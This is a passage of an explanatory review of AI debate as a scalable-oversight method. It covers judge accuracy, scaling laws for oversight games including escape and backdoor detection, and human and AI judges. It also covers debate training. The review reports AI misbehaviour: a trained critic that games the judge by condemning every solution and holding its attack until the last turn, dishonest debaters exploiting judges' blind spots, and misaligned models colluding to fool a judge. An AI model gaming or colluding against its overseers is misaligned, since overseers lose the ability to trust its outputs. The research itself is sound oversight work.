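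Kenton and colleagues tried several ways to help the judges. Showing them up to six solved examples made no significant difference, nor did letting one debater respond to the other within the same round. Asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict either had no effect or made them less accurate. The team suspects that a weak judge's own reasoning distracted it from the debaters' better reasoning.

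Cutting the debate from three rounds to one also made no significant difference, and neither did using a single version of each argument instead of the best of four. Kenton and colleagues consider both results mildly negative for debate, because extra rounds should help expose false claims and best-of-four selection stands in for training.

### Stronger debaters help less

Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. To test whether this holds more widely, Kenton's team used one-round debates to rate five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-four selection. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when it could not see the text, but when nothing was hidden from the judge, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied little. Every debater won more often when it had the correct answer. This advantage had grown with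 the debater's skill in Khan and colleagues' study, but it did not clearly do so in Kenton's.

A smaller replication in 2024 used 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, each with a generated wrong answer and a false proof supporting it. Seven models took part in single-round debates before four judges. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat direct answering, and more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

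The replication also showed how much a debater's rating can depend on the judge. Two GPT judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first among the seven debaters and Llama 2 7B last. One of the two Llama judges ranked Llama 2 13B first, and both Llama judges ranked the much more capable GPT-4o last or close to it. If weak judges prefer arguments from models like themselves, training a debater to persuade them may teach it to imitate their style instead of improving its arguments.

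### Success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will work when the overseen system is much stronger than the overseer. They gave each model a general rating, *g*, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A 400-point difference means people should prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time. They also rated each model's skill at particular oversight games, with separate ratings for playing the overseer and playing the system trying to defeat oversight.

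In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system has some minimum general ability, *g*₁, and stops improving above a second level, *g*₂. Between the two, it rises in a straight line:

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁),

where *E*₁ is the rating at the minimum level and *α* measures how much general ability helps. If *α* is larger for overseers than for the systems they oversee, general progress favours oversight.

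To test debate, Engels and colleagues had 13 models judge and argue in different pairings, using 20 questions from each of four collections. On TruthfulQA, where the judge sees the same material as the debaters, better models were better judges, but stronger debaters were neither more nor less successful at misleading them. The results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ more capable models were not much better in either role. The researchers find it promising that stronger debaters did not overwhelm the judge. However, stronger debaters did not help the judge either, so accuracy depended mainly on the judge's own ability.

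Engels and colleagues then considered *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises an even stronger one. Intermediate steps can help, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a weak overseer would succeed against a much stronger target 50% of the time. A model halfway between them might be 200 points easier to oversee than the target and 200 points better at overseeing than the weak overseer. Each of the two steps would then succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

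With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate at a general gap of 400 points was 51.7% for debate, hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates were much lower for the other games, at 13.5% for finding the hidden villain in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting backdoors in programs and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Random play almost never succeeds in those games, so debate's lead over them is little evidence of its value.

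The figure is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart, so the estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue well beyond that gap.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak judge. In their experiments, one copy of a strong model, the proposer, wrote and defended a solution, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers mainly compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

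The paper covers five pairs of debaters and judges, on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. Each puzzle requires working out a rule from example grids and producing a new grid exactly. In every pair, the debater could solve more of the tasks alone than the judge could. A June 2026 update added three pairs on difficult mathematics problems. The table shows the judges' macro-F1.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
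|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
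| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three of the original five pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

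Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. A proposer's explanation of a puzzle had made judges more willing to accept both correct and wrong solutions. The critic gave them a reason for doubt that they could check, such as an example grid that the proposed rule did not fit.

Given only a solution, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. Adding a critique made it accept 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

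On the mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than with no arguments at all. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the problem and the solution, 0.682 after reading the proposer's defence (consultancy) and 0.746 after a full debate. Only the larger Qwen pair scored higher with debate than with the solution alone.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

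Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Of the two original pairs that gained nothing, one had a critic slightly worse than the judge working from the solution alone, and the other had a critic only 0.7 points better. In the other three pairs, judges who read the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, which implies that the critics were at least 11 points better than the judges working alone.

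For debate to help, the critic has to know something the judge would otherwise miss. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them is not enough, since all the debater models had this advantage, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing.

To see whether judges checked the claims, the team reviewed a sample of their written reasoning. In the three pairs that gained, the judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 88% of their correct verdicts after consultancies and full debates alike. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancies but only 31% after debates, and the Qwen3-4B judge in 67% after consultancies and 53% after debates. Both tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

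Those rates leave out wrong verdicts, so they can't show how often the judge carelessly agreed with a mistaken critic. Elasky and colleagues report in their update that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. Even so, the team suspects that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's greater ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" its opinion. If so, the judge adds little protection against a critic that is wrong or dishonest.

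Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. The successful pairs also tended to contain more capable models, and two of the three worked on the puzzles, which are much harder than the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis and advise developers to compare critic and judge on their own tasks before relying on debate. That comparison requires known answers, so for work nobody can check, developers would have to assume that the critic's advantage carries over.

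### No measurable gain from rebuttals

Removing the rebuttals and keeping only the critic's first statement had no measurable effect. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure for assigning rewards, in which a model answers, an independent critic responds once, and the judge decides.

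Together with Kenton and colleagues' finding that one round worked as well as three, this suggests that model judges benefit from a second opinion and not from the back-and-forth that Irving and colleagues proposed for narrowing a dispute. Rebuttals could still matter in training, since a critic that never faces a reply might learn to raise false objections. The experiment also didn't test rebuttals between debaters who must defend opposite answers.

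Debaters in these experiments argued in ordinary prose, without the rules for breaking up claims that OpenAI had tried in its physics debates. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this unstructured kind of debate.

### Critics that share the judge's mistakes

In every pair that Elasky's team tested, the critic and judge came from the same company, and a commenter on the update pointed out that they might miss the same errors. The proposer and critic were copies of one model. In an early trial on a mathematics problem about giving sweets to 25 students, the proposer wrongly answered 300. The critic checked the arithmetic and called the reasoning sound, but did not question the proposer's interpretation of the problem. When critics made mistakes, they usually approved a bad solution rather than inventing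 a fault in a good one.

Elasky and colleagues think the mistakes that models from the same family share are more likely to matter than any advantage from understanding each other, and they planned to test mixed families. Kenton and colleagues caution, about their 2026 training experiments, that a judge that resembles the model it supervises may fail in different ways from a person supervising a superhuman system. Using a judge from another family may not be enough either. When Carro and colleagues had Claude debate before weaker models from several companies, those judges had mixed results, although human judges improved.

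## Since 2025: people with prior beliefs as judges of AI debates

Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in 2019 to learn whether judges give up a false belief once a debater exposes it. Using language models as debaters made experiments cheaper but did not answer this question. The hidden-story experiments mostly avoided it, because hardly anyone has an opinion about a character in an obscure science-fiction story. Real supervisors will have opinions about the subject of a debate and about how far to trust the AI, and training a debater to win can reward it for exploiting those opinions. In earlier experiments, models given a description of their judge often dropped their own view to suit the judge.

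### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected as judges 34 who shared the mainstream scientific view and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. After three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer, the judge answered again. The judges could ask questions, and the models had reference sources to cite. Each method had 448 sessions.

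| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after (%) | Consultancy: accuracy before and after (%) | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10 (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 (p = 0.2) |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge switched 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. Perhaps people who doubt official advice also doubt an AI adviser. But this difference between the groups' leads is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it could be due to chance.

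The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict which claims they would get wrong. These judges had strong opinions, but the opinions did not consistently favor the wrong answer. It would be a harder test of debate if they had.

Judges were overconfident with both methods, though less so after debates. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy, where they heard a lone adviser. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did with consultancy. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change, and debate's lead over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

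### Judges who trust the model

A supervisor may have no opinion about the subject but still believe the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this belief in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), starting with the transcripts of Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching experiment. In that experiment, people who chatted with a model scored 75.4% on exam questions, better than either people or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model, which suggested they had learned to catch its mistakes.

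Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. In the transcripts, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, since people also ask more about harder questions. On the story questions, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy.

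Suppose people know the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guess among four options on the rest. They will score about 57, as Anthropic's participants did alone. If they instead use this strategy and let a model that is right 66% of the time answer the other 57 questions, they will score about 43 + 38 = 81. The real score would be lower, because people and models tend to know the same things, but the strategy could account for the whole gain even if no one caught any errors.

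People working with a model can correct its errors only while they have knowledge that the model lacks. Once the model has all of its supervisor's knowledge, the two together are exactly as accurate as the model alone, and the supervisor catches none of the model's errors. A good score for people working with a model therefore doesn't show that they can supervise a stronger one.

### Twenty minutes of research

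Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions that few participants could answer themselves. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model (p = 0.003). Another group also read the model's arguments for both answers, a form of debate without rebuttals. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, which are the ones where supervision matters.

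In the second experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Participants were right 73% of the time with this guidance and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no better results than accepting every answer would have.

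The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Finding no contradiction can justify more confidence, but someone who weighs evidence properly will sometimes find one and lose a lot of confidence, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall. The rise therefore points to a real bias, although it was measured on only 12 wrong answers, and a few subjects with misleading search results could have contributed. GPT-4's guidance was also poor. Experts thought only 39% of its questions about those 12 answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

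Neither experiment tested a full debate, but they show how hard it is to improve on a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The COVID-19 study is not such a test, because its adviser had to argue for an assigned answer.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

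In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported on 507 people who judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The ten topics were scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, images of black holes and mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things.

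For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. One general pair is about whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. In one of its specific pairs, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

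Participants first chose a general statement. Carro and colleagues call participants who chose the true one "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose a specific statement, read a three-round debate about it and chose again. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater points out that the Concorde airliner entered service in 1976, and the other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

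The table shows the results for single judges. The p-values are corrected for the number of tests. In the first and last rows, they are for the change in accuracy between the start and end of the debate. In the middle row, where the questions before and after the debate differed, the p-value is for the difference between final accuracy and guessing.

| | People | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | p | Average confidence |
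|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 | 53 → 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 | 57 → 73 |

Debate significantly improved people's answers, while consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. After debates, highly confident judges were more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues combined several groups of judges, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

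Judges who started with a false general belief gained the most from debate, with their accuracy rising from 20.0% to 44.4%. Grounded judges' accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant by itself. Debate narrowed the gap between the two groups, but the judges with the false belief still did worse than chance.

The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than it looks in the table. People in the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, and the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% do not differ significantly in groups this small. The direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, compared with 16 and 18 after a consultancy.

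### Transfer to related questions

If a debate corrects someone's general belief, it should help them answer other questions on the same topic. In the second condition, judges read the debate about the supersonic ban, for example, and then had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

Their accuracy of 58.4% was almost the same as that of people who answered the debated question, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two conditions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The questions also make transfer unusually easy, because anyone the debate convinces that supersonic airliners flew commercially has a strong hint for every other question about them.

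### What the opponent prevents

The two studies used different subjects and debaters, but their judges seem to have changed their minds in similar ways. This table shows the percentage who switched answers among judges who were initially right and among those who were initially wrong.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream judges: right to wrong | 13 | 36 |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges: wrong to right | 43 | 42 |
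| Ten technologies, all judges: right to wrong | 11 | 44 |
| Ten technologies, all judges: wrong to right | 35 | 41 |

A lone adviser corrected mistaken judges about as often as a debate did. Adding an opponent helped by stopping judges from abandoning a correct answer. This matters because Irving and Askell feared that debaters would win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses, and the opponent made judges less vulnerable.

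However, advisers had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which caused much of the harm that the opponent prevented. Both studies leave open whether debate would still beat an adviser that chose its own answer and was usually right.

### AI judges and what they already know

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI judges. The table compares the AI judges' accuracy when they were not told what to believe with the human result.

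| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < 0.01 |

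Only two of the eight changes are significant, and they go in opposite directions. The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not, but this is about improvement, not final accuracy. The five commercial models, at the top of the list, were more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate. The facts were probably in their training data, so debate had little to add.

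The small open models had a different problem as judges, a strong bias towards whichever argument came first. Carro and colleagues showed them every debate in both orders. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Their losses therefore reflect how badly they read a debate more than the debaters' ability to deceive them.

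To make the models more like the human judges, the researchers also instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% afterwards when it was given the false belief, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was given the true one. Debate seemed to push it further towards whatever it had been told to believe, though neither change is significant. When the results for both beliefs are combined, two models improved significantly: GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%.

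It is doubtful that any of this resembles changing one's mind. The judge had instructions to answer authentically from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that gives the wrong answer may just be playing its assigned role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may have conflicted.

### Why the studies disagree about AI judges

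Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic. They gave GPT-4o judges the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics of their human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the assigned persona and 77.3% if they didn't. People were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. Debate also beat consultancy for every kind of judge.

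Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beats consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, whereas Carro and colleagues mainly compared answers before and after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after debates, but it fell slightly further after consultancies, to 76.6%, though the difference between the two methods was not significant. Debate can therefore do better than consultancy and still leave the judge less accurate than with no advice.

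In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the assigned false belief also implied the wrong answer to every question on the topic, whereas a sceptical view of the pandemic didn't determine the answer to most of the COVID-19 claims. If half the judges hold the false belief and all of them stay in character, their average accuracy will be about 50% however good the debate is.

Rahman and colleagues' debaters could also cite sources they were given, while Carro and colleagues' debaters had no special access to evidence. Debate helped AI judges a great deal in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the judge could not see the story. The three results are consistent if debate helps a model mainly by supplying facts it lacks, which is the explanation Carro and colleagues favour.

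AI judges with personas are still not a substitute for human ones. In debates, they agreed with the people they were imitating 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were independent. The personas may have made GPT-4o a better judge of these claims, but they hardly reproduced people's mistakes. An experimenter would need judges that make those mistakes to find out how debaters could exploit them.

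### One blind spot and many judges

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) concerns debates that narrow to one small claim. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, dishonest debaters could win by exploiting systematic errors in a judge's verdicts, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of small claims but always wrong about the other 1%. If a liar can steer the debate towards any of 500 claims, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them falls in the judge's blind spot. Suppose instead that three judges vote, each with a different 1% blind spot. The liar then needs a claim that at least two of them get wrong, and the chance that one exists among the 500 is about 14%. If all three have the same blind spot, the chance is still 99%, and adding more judges who share it won't help.

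Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. For the human vote, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any human condition. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028).

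These gains look larger than voting contributed. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, individual accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, and majority voting exaggerates a change that crosses 50%. Three independent voters who are each right 59% of the time would have a correct majority about 63% of the time, close to the observed figure. Voting therefore added about 4 points to the final accuracy, and weighting votes by confidence changed the result in a net two of 72 groups.

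Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Among those who talked in small groups after a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among those who deliberated with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant gain.

AI juries usually reached the wrong verdict when most of their judges had been given a false belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers gave either two judges the true general belief and one the false belief, or the reverse. After a debate, the majority vote was right 95.5% of the time when most judges had the true belief and 12.1% when most had the false one. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), mainly because panels that had been right switched to the wrong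 answer during discussion.

Mixed panels used five models from three companies and gave the judges different personas. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while accuracy in panels of identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to switch if it was wrong than if it was right. In the panels of identical judges, it was more likely to switch if it was right, though that difference was not significant.

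This supports the argument that uniform juries preserve shared errors and gives some support to the idea that diversity helps. But the mixed panels differed in both models and personas, so it is unclear which mattered. Their judges also followed the assigned false beliefs less closely, so they started with more correct answers to share. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, which is the case in the example above.

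Their debaters each defended one assigned statement. They had no information about the judge's beliefs and no training against that judge, and they also weren't looking for blind spots. The results show how juries cope with ordinary disagreement. A jury would have much more trouble with a debater that had learned over thousands of games which claims that jury gets wrong, but such a debater would be hard to produce in an experiment with people.

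## Since 2024: training models to win debates

The 2018 proposal was about training models, but most experiments since then have tested whether a judge decides correctly when people or already trained models argue, which is easier. Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate helps a weak judge assign better rewards, but even they did not train a model on those rewards. An already trained model has had no chance to learn what misleads a particular judge, so a method that does well in a fixed test could still fail in training.

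Debate can also be used only during training. In the runs that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in August 2026, the developer discards the critic and the judge once training is over and uses only the proposer's first answer. The team adds that finished models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so it is safer to start debate training before models are inclined to collude.

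### One training step

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles on mathematics problems. One step goes roughly as follows:

1. The model receives a problem and the proposer's instructions. It reasons privately and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, now with the critic's instructions, reads the problem and the visible solution and writes a short critique.
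3. A weaker judge model reads everything except the private reasoning and decides eight times, independently, whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded solutions and well-rewarded critiques more likely. The judge stays the same throughout.

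To decide which solutions and critiques to reward more, the program picks one turn at random for each problem, keeps the earlier turns fixed, and has the model write several versions of that turn. Suppose it picks the critique, and the model writes four critiques of the same solution. The judge gives the proposer six of eight votes after three of the critiques, but only two after the fourth. The critic's rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so training makes critiques like the fourth more likely.

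This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. It can make the critic better at finding real mistakes, which proposers then have to avoid, or better at bluffing, depending on which the fourth critique did.

### Preference training on hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan's earlier runs at Anthropic had not clearly shown this. They used two-round debates about stories from QuALITY that the judge couldn't see. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and were first trained to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team had trained on human judges' verdicts because the ordinary version was overconfident and too quick to agree with a single adviser.

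The debaters then trained on their own debates using a version of *direct preference optimization*, a method that trains a model on pairs of texts, one better than the other. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each, giving four endings after two rounds. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer across the endings that followed from that speech.

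Suppose one opening speech leads to endings with 70% and 50% confidence, and the other leads to two endings with 40%. Their rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. The training target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech is

σ(7 × (0.6 − 0.4)) = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80,

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, and 7 is a setting the researchers chose after a few trials. The standard method would record only that the first speech was better. This one also uses the size of its lead, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.

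The debater won 31% of its debates against versions of itself from other points in training before this stage, and 67% after it. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the final version debated than when two copies of the starting version did, or about 17 more correct answers on the 433 test questions. The gain is small, but training rewarded the debaters based only on the judge's confidence, without using the correct answers.

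Training advisers without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate, although the judge came to side with them 50% of the time instead of 36%. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while advisers quoted about 70% fewer, a barely statistically significant change, and mostly repeated themselves. Versions of the debater that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98. For advisers the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what works on one particular judge.

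The team also tested the trained advisers in pairs to see which part of a debate helps the judge. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| Method | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68 |
| Two advisers, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
| Two advisers, judged side by side (double consultancy) | 75 |
| Debate | 77 |

Debate improved the judge's accuracy by nine points over a single adviser. Seven of those points come from hearing both cases, which leaves only two for any benefit from having the debaters face each other. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater can reply, as after two-round ones. Arnesen and colleagues therefore doubt that the judge made much use of rebuttals. They suspect that the opponent matters more during training, because an empty assertion looks worse next to a case with evidence.

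However, the difference between debate and its baselines may not be robust. In the team's preliminary one-round trials with other models, judges also became more accurate as advisers became more skilled. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the study could not show whether training makes a model answer more questions correctly.

### A proposer that picks its own answer

A 2026 experiment with the open model Qwen3-30B measured that directly. The proposer wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, a second copy of the model criticized it, and a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether it was valid. The researchers compared two forms of debate against a baseline in which the proposer faced the judge alone. They also trained a proposer with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which bases the reward on the known correct answers. RLVR isn't available for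 the questions debate is meant for, but it shows roughly how much the model could learn if the judge never erred.

Proposer accuracy rose under every method. With the weaker judge, both forms of debate led to accuracy between that of the lone proposer and that of RLVR, as the researchers had hoped. When another copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, all the methods did about equally well, because that judge could already distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

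In the longer debates, however, where the critic spoke last, the accuracy of the Llama judge's verdicts fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. It had also learned to sound satisfied at first and save its attack for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

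The proposer kept improving even under such a judge. The research group Arcadia Alignment points out that training can work without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as its verdicts are informative on average. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a correct solution still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions. This stops working once the critic wins every time, because right and wrong solutions then earn the same reward.

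The experiment was a first attempt, with one run per method, and the researchers had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the lone proposer. They estimated that 100 steps of the longer debate, or 51,200 debates, cost about $250. The same amount would have paid a human debater for about eight hours at the $30 an hour that OpenAI offered in 2020.

### Does the critic need training?

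The Qwen experiment did not compare self-play with training the proposer against a fixed critic. If a fixed critic works as well, self-play is an unnecessary complication. Arcadia Alignment investigated this in 2026, using best-of-N selection on both sides as a low-compute substitute for training.

A model wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this cost about $500 per question. A weaker judge then read the arguments about each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. A solution's score depends on how well it holds up against real critiques, whereas best-of-N in the earlier study by Khan and colleagues tested arguments against a dummy reply.

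An invented example with two solutions and two critiques of each shows what the selection does. Each figure is the judge's probability, in percent, that the solution is correct.

| | No critique | First critique | Second critique | Average critique | Harshest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 90 | 80 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Correct solution | 70 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

The wrong solution wins without a critic, but the correct one wins by 10 points with an ordinary critic, whose critiques are a random mixture. Always using the harshest critique widens that lead to 40 points, but it doesn't change proposer accuracy because the correct solution was already winning.

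The main test used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, drawn from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy and countered the drop in programming. But choosing the most effective of ten critiques, instead of using a single critique without selection, made no measurable difference in any of the three areas.

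Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the puzzles and programming problems but lowered it on the formal proofs. On the proofs, giving the proposer more time to think also worked better than adding a debate.

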